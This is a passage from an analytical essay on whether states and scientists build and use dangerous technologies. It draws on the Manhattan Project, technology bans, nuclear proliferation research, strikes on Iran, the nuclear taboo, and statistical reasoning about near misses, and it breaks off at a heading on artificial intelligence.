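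Many others did agree. A laboratory in Washington promised to withhold its papers, and two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, backed the plan. Niels Bohr supported it too, though he doubted that it would work. But the French refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they believed in open science. They wanted to be first so they could raise money for nuclear power, and they expected private copies of papers to reach Germany anyway. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, especially as its only promoters seemed to be two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

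In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account, Smyth gives a simpler reason for Joliot's refusal, apparently the publication of a single letter in an American journal. Either way, Joliot's doubts that others would stay silent seem to have mattered.

Self-censorship largely collapsed at this point, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. It later recovered, and Weart writes that it was fairly complete a little over a year after the first attempt. In 1940 Fermi kept secret his finding that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists, misled by a poor measurement of their own, gave up on graphite, a form of carbon. That may have delayed them, though their programme was short of resources anyway.

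Szilard had meanwhile changed his approach. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Einstein, that encouraged the United States to start work on an atomic bomb. From 1942 he was chief physicist at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. His change of mind makes sense in the assurance game, where building is the best reply for anyone who no longer believes the other side will refrain.

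The fear of a German bomb was mistaken. As Bostrom notes, many of the scientists had justified their work by that danger, but they carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. If they had been playing an assurance game, Germany's defeat should have removed their reason to build. In a prisoner's dilemma they would still have had a reason, because building alone is the best outcome. The American government acted as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. The scientists' choice may be better explained by habit, the war against Japan and a wish to see whether the bomb would work.

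Some scientists in Chicago objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck, with Szilard as a member, sent the government the Franck Report. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control of the weapon much harder. It proposed first showing the bomb to the world over a desert or a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States first tested the bomb on 16 July, then used it to destroy Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

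### Decision or momentum

Historians disagree about whether anyone really decided to use the atomic bomb. In the familiar account, President Truman weighed the bomb against a bloody invasion of Japan and chose the bomb. That account comes largely from "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb", a 1947 article by Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War. Wellerstein (2013) describes the article as the official response to a public argument that had begun almost as soon as the bombs fell.

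Hunt, in *The Atomic Bombs and the End of World War II*, finds very little documentary evidence that Truman made an affirmative decision to use the bomb. He thinks we can say with certainty only that Truman didn't stop a process that already had enormous momentum when he became president in April 1945. Wellerstein has since gone further. According to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, he argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and made only one major decision, a different one that he didn't fully understand.

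Peter Kuznick, a historian who is critical of the bombings, writes that Truman faced a weighty decision and had plenty of warning. On 25 April 1945 Stimson and General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, briefed him at length. Stimson told him that atomic bombs might completely destroy modern civilisation.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kuznick's evidence shows that Truman knew enough to intervene, and Hunt points out that nobody has found a record of him making a decision. A president who knows what is coming and lets it happen is responsible for it, but he hasn't compared the options in the way Stimson's article suggests. The planners were also preparing both to use the bomb and to invade, and didn't see these as alternatives.

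Truman halted further atomic bombing on 10 August, telling his cabinet that he couldn't bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people. So a president could stop the attacks in a day. But in the summer of 1945 they would go ahead almost by default unless somebody intervened. Most of the people in charge had assumed since 1942 that they were building a weapon to use it, and by that summer American bombers were already burning Japanese cities.

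The war that led the United States to build the atomic bomb also made the country likely to use it. Hiroshima is therefore poor evidence of what a government would do with a bomb it had built in peacetime to deter an attack.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

People who work on dangerous technologies often defend themselves by saying that somebody else would do the work if they refused. "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 essay by the philosopher Glover (Polish version: *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003), discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He accepts that the research shouldn't happen at all, but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he doesn't.

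Glover observes that the defence "if I don't do it, someone else will" would excuse almost anything, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. But he finds it hard to refute if consequences are all that matter. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. A full description of the act has to include that someone else would otherwise do it, and if everyone in that position took the job, the result would be the same. Ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. A state that disarms because it would be good if all states disarmed may be the only one to do it, and may not survive.

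Glover's better answer is to count side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, whereas his replacement may never have cared about doing useful work. A refusal on principle can also influence colleagues, unlike a disappointed applicant's failure to get the job. And a scientist who takes the job while despising it, perhaps planning to work slowly, may find that the dishonesty spreads to the rest of his life. He admits these effects won't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other offer may do no harm by accepting.

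For the scientist in Glover's example, the claim that somebody else will do it is true almost by definition, because another qualified applicant is already waiting. The claim is much less certain for states, because a rival must be able to build the weapon, be willing to pay for it, and intend to build it even if nobody else does. In the 1940s the claim was wrong about Germany, at least during the war, but right about the Soviet Union. However, the Soviet government gave its project the highest priority only after the United States had shown that the bomb worked, and nobody knows how soon it would have built one otherwise.

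Even if someone else will build a technology that one group refuses to build, they will usually build it later, and the delay may be valuable. Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, says that without its spies the Soviet Union would have had its bomb at most a year or two later. Suppose a weapon carries a 1% annual risk of use, and a defence against it will arrive in twenty years whatever happens. Building the weapon now creates a total risk of about 18%, while building it two years later creates a risk of about 16.5%. If the danger lasts for twenty years from whenever somebody builds the weapon, the same delay only postpones the danger, and it helps only if people use the time to prepare.

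A delay can also mean that the war that would have given somebody a reason to use a weapon ends before the weapon is ready. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, an invasion or the Soviet Union's entry into the war. Its staff had a motive to say so, because they wanted credit for conventional bombing. But if they were right, the war would have ended before the United States had a working bomb if the Manhattan Project had taken five months longer. That is a short delay for a project that took several years.

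The belief that somebody else will go ahead can also be self-fulfilling. In the assurance game, a state should refrain if it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will refrain, and build if it thinks the chance is 40%, even though the rival may be no different in the two cases. If each state expects the other to build, both will build, and both will think they were right.

Szilard's plan was more fragile than an agreement between two parties because it needed every laboratory to stay silent. If four other laboratories each had an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them would was about 66%. With ten laboratories, it would be about 35%. So a physicist could think each of her colleagues would probably keep quiet and still reasonably expect the pact to fail. The French had other reasons to publish, but their doubts helped cause the failure they expected. Weart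 thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist had written to them about it.

Glover calls this kind of effect a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells lowers confidence and so makes others sell. Spirals can also go upwards, as when a small party wins enough votes to persuade more people that it is worth voting for. Nobody can predict how many refusals it takes to start a spiral, but the possibility gives a consequentialist a reason to count a single refusal as worth more than its immediate effect.

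### Technologies that people held back

Competition does not always lead people to build a useful weapon. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, collects cases in which governments tried to stop a technology, with mixed results. One of the clearest successes is the protocol against using lasers that blind people, which states agreed in 1995, when such weapons were close to production. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that a weapon of military interest had been banned before its use in battle. The protocol came into force in 1998 and has had wide support, although armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get around it.

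A 1977 convention prohibits hostile changes to the weather or the environment if their effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The United States had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to try to increase rainfall over enemy supply routes, so at least one government wanted to use the weather in war. But states gave up very little by promising not to, because cloud seeding was unreliable and, as Sandberg notes, militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist.

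Most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning after scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep. Sandberg thinks the ban has worked simply because hardly anyone wants to clone a person. Scientists had a similar norm against editing the genes of embryos, but some people did want to do that. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. He had needed only a small team and some willing parents. The condemnation was nearly universal, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

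Sandberg concludes from his cases that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, or when its use is obvious. It also helps if few people want the technology, and if one authority can make and enforce the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to watch, when they have strong reasons to want it, or when many parties are involved in the decision. The American attempt to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s failed largely because computer code is easy to move.

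The effect of a rule also depends on whether it targets research or use. The laser protocol and the weather convention forbid use and leave most research alone, so they don't depend on keeping anyone ignorant. By contrast, Sandberg says that drug laws sharply reduced scientific research on banned drugs, while criminals went on producing and improving the drugs. Scientists usually work in the open and depend on grants and reputation, so they obey bans that smugglers ignore. A law can therefore slow the growth of knowledge about a technology without doing much to stop its use.

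A sceptic can object that the successful cases show low demand rather than restraint. The objection is convincing for cloning and mostly convincing for the weather, where the means were missing. It is less convincing for blinding lasers, since a Chinese company had already displayed a portable one at an arms fair in 1995. But armies have many other ways to disable soldiers, so they could give this one up with little loss.

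Other cases in Sandberg's collection don't fit the objection well. The European Union has kept genetically modified crops to a small area, although farmers in the Americas evidently find them worth growing on a huge scale. Chemical weapons killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and many states could make them. Some governments have broken the ban on them, but Sandberg thinks they would be far more widespread without it. These examples don't show that states would give up a weapon they thought could decide a war. Europe doesn't risk losing a war by restricting modified crops, and chemical weapons are of limited use against troops with masks and suits.

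Another problem with the objection is that demand for a weapon isn't fixed. Soldiers may not want a weapon because they find it abhorrent or because their government would lose allies by using it, and a ban can strengthen both reasons. The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that building alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and a treaty may help lower that payoff. Whether people hold back out of principle or indifference hardly matters for forecasting whether they will build a technology, as long as they keep holding back, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to use the laser protocol as a model for banning a weapon that generals badly want.

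Sandberg is not hopeful about the worst cases. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, and he expects that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies that need little equipment, despite any ban. How much that matters depends on how much harm a single breach can do. He Jiankui's experiments led to the birth of three children, and the norm against editing embryos survived. With the easy nukes of Bostrom's story, one person breaking the ban would be enough to destroy a city.

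## Nuclear weapons: who could build, who built and who used

Real nuclear weapons are far harder to make than the ones in Bostrom's story, and only states have ever made them. The cases are few enough to count, so the history since 1945 can show whether states that could build the bomb did so and whether states that had it used it.

### Ten states out of 32

*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts ten states that have obtained nuclear weapons and 32 that have at some time had nuclear latency, the ability to make the material for a bomb. The 32 include the ten, although the paper generally reserves the word "latent" for states that have not yet used this ability to get weapons. So 31% of the states that have had latency have also had nuclear weapons. Of the other 22, five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a weapons programme, and 17 had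 one at some point.

The chance that the next state to become latent will build a bomb could be lower or higher than 31%. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first plants in order to make bombs, so they had decided to build them before they became latent. A country that starts enriching uranium to fuel its power stations may be much less likely to build a bomb. On the other hand, some of the 22 latent states without a bomb may still build one.

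In the same breakdown, 27 of the 32 states (84%) had a weapons programme at some time. Whitlark and Mehta found in their statistical analysis that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity drove states to acquire latency, while energy needs generally did not. Many governments therefore got the ability because they were at least thinking about the weapon. But 17 of those 27 had no weapon when the article appeared, so even wanting a bomb and being able to make the material for one were often not enough.

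Latency can be useful without a bomb, which gives a state a reason not to build one. West Germany used its latency to get better terms from the United States in exchange for renouncing nuclear weapons. Some writers call latency a "virtual deterrent", because an enemy may hesitate to attack a state that could respond by building a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta's research suggests that this benefit may be overstated, but believing in it can be enough to persuade a government not to build a bomb.

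### The forecasts of 1963

In February 1963 the US Defense Department predicted that eight more states would get nuclear weapons, for a total of twelve. *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021) reports that President Kennedy warned in March 1963 of up to 25 new nuclear states within a decade. At his press conference, Kennedy said somewhat more cautiously that he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded, and he mentioned 25 as a possible total in the 1970s.

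Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Since 1963, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the original four, and South Africa has given up its weapons. Six newcomers is fairly close to the Defense Department's estimate of eight, but the sixth, North Korea, did not test a bomb until 2006. Kennedy's larger estimates were much too high.

The Defense Department's memo listed reasons why states able to build nuclear weapons might choose not to, including cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, moral pressure and the reactions of other countries.

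Most observers, according to Squassoni, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did most to stop the spread. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body. How much credit the treaty deserves is unclear, because a government that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing. But the superpowers also put pressure on allies who did want one. Kennedy's warning was conditional, and people believed it and acted on it, which may be part of the reason his forecast turned out wrong.

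### How much capability matters

Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, examined whether a country that becomes able to make nuclear weapons must eventually do so. His publisher calls his model the first statistical model of why particular countries became nuclear powers when they did. He compiled past decisions to start weapons programmes and modelled the technical means and costs of building a bomb. He compared the hypothesis of a technological imperative, that countries start programmes because they have become able to, with the hypothesis that they start when they have a motive.

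He found that political and military factors explained why states had acquired nuclear weapons or gone without, and that a technological imperative did not control the pace. His result is strong evidence against the claim that capable states build promptly. It can't rule out the claim that they all build eventually, since no finite record could. Still, only a few more states have acquired nuclear weapons in the four decades since his book, although many more countries now have advanced industries.

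Later researchers gave capability a larger role. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way followed countries from 1945 to 2000 and distinguished between exploring a weapon (seriously considering it), pursuing one (taking an important step towards it, such as a cabinet decision) and acquiring one. Industrial capacity and outside threats made states more likely to go ahead, while protection by a great power made them less likely to. Growing richer made poor countries more likely to go ahead, but it made countries above a certain level of wealth less likely to.

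Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), scored each country on resources such as uranium deposits, metallurgists, nuclear engineers, explosives specialists and enough electricity. Countries with higher scores were more likely to start weapons programmes. Security concerns also mattered, and domestic politics helped to explain which states ended up with weapons.

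Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) lists 28 states that had a power reactor in operation or under construction and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. They include Japan, Finland, Ukraine and both Germanys, all of which had reason to worry about their neighbours. Many analysts had expected nuclear power to spread the bomb, because a country that runs power reactors trains nuclear engineers and produces plutonium in its used fuel.

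From 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid, 17 states pursued nuclear weapons. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had started a nuclear energy programme before pursuing weapons, and only Argentina already had a reactor running. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

Miller also found that countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.20% for other countries. When he counted only reactors in operation, the order reversed, with 0.17% for countries that had one and 0.25% for the rest. These percentages rest on very few events. The 0.51% comes from 780 country-years, which means only four new weapons programmes, and the 0.17% comes from just one.

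Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, so Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for such differences. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven models, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any of the nine. In one model that adjusted for wealth and industry, countries with an energy programme had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year compared with countries without one. Countries with basic industrial capacity, measured by their steel and electricity, had 7.24 times the odds of those without it.

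Even a factor of seven can leave a weapons programme unlikely, because it multiplies a very small chance. If a country without industry had a 0.1% chance of starting a programme each year, a country with industry would have a chance of about 0.7%. If those chances held for fifty years, the chance of ever starting would be about 5% without industry and 30% with it. Industry would then make a large difference, but most industrial countries would still never start a programme.

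Miller thinks nuclear energy programmes have two political effects that offset the technical help they give to building a bomb. They attract attention, since foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies have reason to watch a country's reactors. They also make sanctions more painful. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to a group of suppliers that demands inspections. A government that wants a bomb may therefore do better to build a small secret plant and no power stations. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, partly because its analysts expected Iraq to start with a power reactor.

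Miller calls the old fear that nuclear power would lead to weapons at least partly a self-defeating prophecy, because governments that believed it created the inspections and export rules that made it false. If he is right, that limits how far his results apply to other technologies. Powerful states spent decades trying to break the connection between nuclear knowledge and weapons, and the connection might be much stronger for other technologies without such efforts.

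These researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Jo and Gartzke's score and Singh and Way's industrial measure separate countries that could never have made a bomb from those that might have. Such measures unsurprisingly predict weapons programmes, and Miller himself writes that a test of nuclear know-how in general would be close to tautological, since building a bomb requires some. Meyer looks at countries that are already able to build one. In those countries, feeling threatened and having a powerful ally seem to matter more than the number of engineers.

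### Trying and failing

Even a state with money, engineers and a strong motive may fail to build a nuclear weapon. The political scientist Jacques Hymans pointed out in 2012 that all seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one later, three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. The knowledge had become easier to get by then, so the later projects should have been faster if knowledge were the main obstacle.

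In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans argues that building the bomb requires scientists and engineers who can work as professionals, and that rulers in states with weak institutions ruin their projects by bullying experts and demanding quick results. On this view, Saddam Hussein was partly responsible for Iraq's shortage of skill.

But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force in 1970. Export controls and sanctions tightened over the next decade, and Miller reports that the United States wholly or partly stopped proposed sales of sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got stricter safeguards on them. Outside pressure could therefore explain much of the slowdown that Hymans attributes to bad management. Both probably contributed, but their effects are hard to separate with so few projects. If management was the main problem, a well-run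 state could still build a bomb quickly even if suppliers restricted sales.

Of the 17 states that Miller counts as having pursued a nuclear weapon after 1954, seven got one. Having a nuclear energy programme made little difference. Four of the nine states with a programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only state that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up. It made six bombs from highly enriched uranium during the late 1970s and the 1980s and had begun work on a seventh. After F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, he ordered the programme to end. Workers dismantled the bombs, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and in 1993 De Klerk told the public about the programme and its end.

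The government's reasons for having the bombs had mostly disappeared. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union no longer seemed a threat, and De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Some observers suspect that the white government also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. The people who had designed and built the bombs still knew how to make them, and South Africa kept a stock of highly enriched uranium under inspection, but three decades later it has not built another bomb.

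Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory after 1991, but they had inherited those weapons and did not fully control them. Their cases are better evidence about possession than about know-how. South Africa had gone through every step from theory to finished bombs and still gave them up. It is a single case, though, and the change of circumstances that made disarmament possible was unusually complete.

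### Iran and the limits of bombing

Other states have used force to try to reverse Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment to 3.67%, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has said that this is enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, but that it doesn't mean Iran has one.

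Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The two countries began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) reports a ceasefire in April, a memorandum in June, and then renewed American strikes in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. The conflict was still unresolved on 4 December, when CBS News' *Live Updates* reported attacks on tankers, an American blockade, and President Trump's remark that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

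Grossi has consistently argued that bombing can't eliminate Iran's nuclear capabilities. "You cannot unlearn what you've learned," he said in March, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He described centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, as mostly a matter of metalwork. Iran knows how to bend and weld the metal, and it may have dozens of suitable workshops that are not nuclear sites. Asked whether this war could destroy Iran's nuclear ambitions and capabilities, he said no war could, short of a nuclear one. At a Milken Institute (2026) event in May, he said that making centrifuges again would be complicated but not impossible.

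Iranian officials agree with Grossi. Press TV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026) reports that Iran's delegation told the IAEA's board in September that no amount of force could destroy the country's nuclear capabilities. Iran has an interest in persuading its enemies that more bombing would be pointless, so its statement adds little to Grossi's.

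Strikes leave published theory untouched, but they may erode practical know-how. Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the survivors can't practise on plants that no longer work. But a programme that ran for decades and made advanced centrifuges must have trained many people, so killing some of them is more likely to slow the work than to end it.

US strikes in June 2025 badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. That month, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges enriching uranium again "in a matter of months" (Michigan Public, 2025). On 27 October 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities (Boston 25 News, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes*, 2026). Both statements can be true,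 because the first was about what Iran could do. If they are, Iran has been able to restart enrichment for more than a year and has not visibly done so.

"Visibly" matters here because inspectors have not entered the damaged plants since the attacks, and the IAEA relies on satellite images, which don't show what people are doing in a workshop or a tunnel. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the first war. In November, according to Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran also has good reason not to rebuild where its enemies can see it, so the absence of visible rebuilding at the old sites may be due to fear of another attack rather than a lack of interest.

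The missing uranium is a more immediate danger than the surviving knowledge. Enriched uranium may survive under the rubble when bombs destroy a plant. In March the IAEA estimated that a little more than 200 kilograms of the 60% material was still at Isfahan, with more at Natanz, but it can't verify this. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying that the agency has been unable to verify that none of it has been diverted. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes in the early stages, so a state that starts at 60% needs far fewer centrifuges and much less time than one that starts with natural uranium.

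Strikes may also change what a government wants. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, closing one route to the bomb, Iraq turned to a more secret one and acquired enrichment technology largely without other countries noticing. Miller writes that Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapons capability when the Gulf War of 1991 ended the programme. Iran might make the same choice, or it might conclude that another attempt would bring another war.

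In 2019 Whitlark and Mehta suggested that more states might copy Iran's slow approach through latency, because Iran had suffered less than Iraq and Syria, whose facilities had been attacked. That comparison no longer holds, since Iran's facilities have now been attacked too. Some states may decide that latency is too dangerous to pursue, while others may decide that they would be safer if they went on to build a weapon.

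### Why nobody has used one since 1945

No state has used nuclear weapons in war in the 81 years since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although ten states have had them and several of those have fought long wars with heavy losses.

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation convincingly explains why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other, but it works less well as an explanation when only one side has the weapons. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, even though neither enemy had any to retaliate with. In both wars, however, a nuclear-armed rival was supporting the other side.

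States without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that had them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In 2026 Iran responded to the American and Israeli attacks by striking Israel and American bases across the region, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*. None of these attacks led to a nuclear reply, and the attacking governments apparently had not expected one.

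The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint to a taboo. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she traces how American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a civilised country doesn't use. Some of her best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo surrounding atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was constraining them. By the Gulf War of 1991, she argues, senior officials barely considered nuclear use a real option.

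Others think the weapons weren't much use in the wars that states fought. In the 1960s a group of physicists, including Freeman Dyson, studied what small nuclear weapons could do for the American army in Vietnam. They concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive military advantage, because the enemy was dispersed in the jungle. They also concluded that American bases would make better targets if the other side obtained such weapons. Colin Powell, the highest-ranking American officer during the Gulf War, had his staff look into a nuclear attack on Iraqi divisions in the desert. Seriously damaging even one division would have taken many weapons.

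These explanations can all be true, and they overlap. A weapon is less useful if using it would disgust a country's allies, and a leader who calls an attack immoral may also fear retaliation. But the explanations lead to different forecasts. If nuclear weapons have stayed unused because they are too large and inaccurate to be useful, a government might be tempted to use smaller, more accurate ones. A taboo could be strong for decades and then collapse after one government broke it and went unpunished. Deterrence does not protect a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally with them.

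The last explanation is luck. On this view, the weapons could easily have gone off during a crisis, so the long peace is weak evidence of restraint.

### What people tell pollsters

If most people felt a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons, they should oppose it even when it would help. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on which group the respondent was in.

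About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when it was as effective as the conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work. If these people had felt strongly bound by the taboo, effectiveness should have made little difference. Most of them seem to have been avoiding nuclear weapons for practical reasons that no longer applied once the nuclear strike was more likely to work.

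Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), with a story modelled on the end of the Second World War. In the story, Iran has attacked an American warship, the United States has invaded, and the invasion has stalled. The president can keep fighting, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% of Americans preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48% preferred it if it would kill two million.

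Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later reported in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also support nuclear strikes that promised a military advantage. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iran experiment and found that small changes to it, such as prompting people to think about the laws of war, could weaken support for attacks on civilians.

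Members of the public don't decide whether to launch, and ordering an imaginary strike in a survey has no consequences. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), examined records of American war games in which officials and experts played the leaders. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the scenario gave them reasons to. A taboo may therefore be stronger among the people who advise presidents than among voters. But the surveys give reason to doubt that public outrage would restrain a president who wanted to use the bomb. In a bad enough war, many voters might approve, at least at first.

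The United States went to war with Iran in 2026, but it has fought mainly with aircraft and ships. It therefore has not faced the choice described in the survey, between the lives of 20,000 American soldiers and an Iranian city.

### What 81 years without use can show

A long run without nuclear war is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the annual risk of use were a constant 1%, the chance of getting through 81 years would be 0.99^81, or 44%, so that outcome would not be surprising. The same calculation for other levels of risk shows how little the record rules out.

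| Constant annual risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99% |

The usual statistical standard rules out a constant annual risk at the 95% level if the observed record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring under it. That excludes only risks above about 3.6% a year. The remaining risks range from ones that make use nearly certain within a century to ones that make it unlikely.

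The record shifts the odds between the remaining figures, but not by much. Suppose someone in 1945 thought annual risks of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely. The years since without nuclear use were about twice as probable under the lower figure (92% against 44%), so that person should now give it a probability of about two-thirds. Their estimate of the next century's danger would still depend heavily on their initial guess.

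The risk has surely varied over time. If Kennedy was right that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in war, that crisis alone was more dangerous than thirty years at 1% a year. Even so, the world would have had up to a two in three chance of getting through it. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore consistent with either a small, steady risk or one concentrated in a few weeks of crisis.

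More states also have nuclear weapons now than for much of the period. The years that each state has had them add up to a little over 500. If every state had the same yearly chance of using one, independently of the others, the record would rule out a chance above about 0.6% for each state. For nine such states together, that allows an annual risk of up to roughly 5%, compared with 3.6% in the simpler calculation. So if each new holder adds to the danger, the record is even weaker evidence that the current risk is low.

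The use of a single nuclear bomb would leave billions of people alive to record it, so survivorship bias hardly affects a count of the years without one. The bias would matter a great deal for a war that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to count the years after it.

### Near misses

The evidence includes what happened during those years as well as how many there were. In October 1962 American destroyers dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

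Near misses matter because the absence of nuclear use since 1945 could mean either that dangerous moments almost never happen or that they happen often and have so far ended well. If there were 20 serious near misses, each with a 5% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance that none would do so is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The average risk would then be a little over 1% a year, which is consistent with the record, and there would be good reason to reject the more comfortable figure of 0.1%.

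If each of those 20 events had a 20% chance of ending in use, the world would have had only about a 1% chance of escaping all of them. Anyone who believes they were all that close must also believe the world was extraordinarily lucky. It is more likely that some were less close than they look. Petrov, for example, could not have launched anything himself, and the officers above him might also have doubted the warning.

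The main dispute is therefore over how close each incident came to nuclear use, and there is no good way to measure that. Optimists can cite a false alarm that somebody caught as evidence that the system worked, and pessimists can answer that it worked because of who happened to be on duty. Governments also keep many incidents secret, so the public list is probably incomplete, while the best-known stories may have grown more dramatic with retelling.

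Some near misses are evidence about the risk of accidents rather than about use in war. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode, and an American weapons engineer later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. If the switch had failed, the bomb would have exploded without anyone deciding to use it. That risk came from possessing the weapons, and no taboo or threat of retaliation would have reduced it.

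## Artificial intelligence: published methods, trained systems and release

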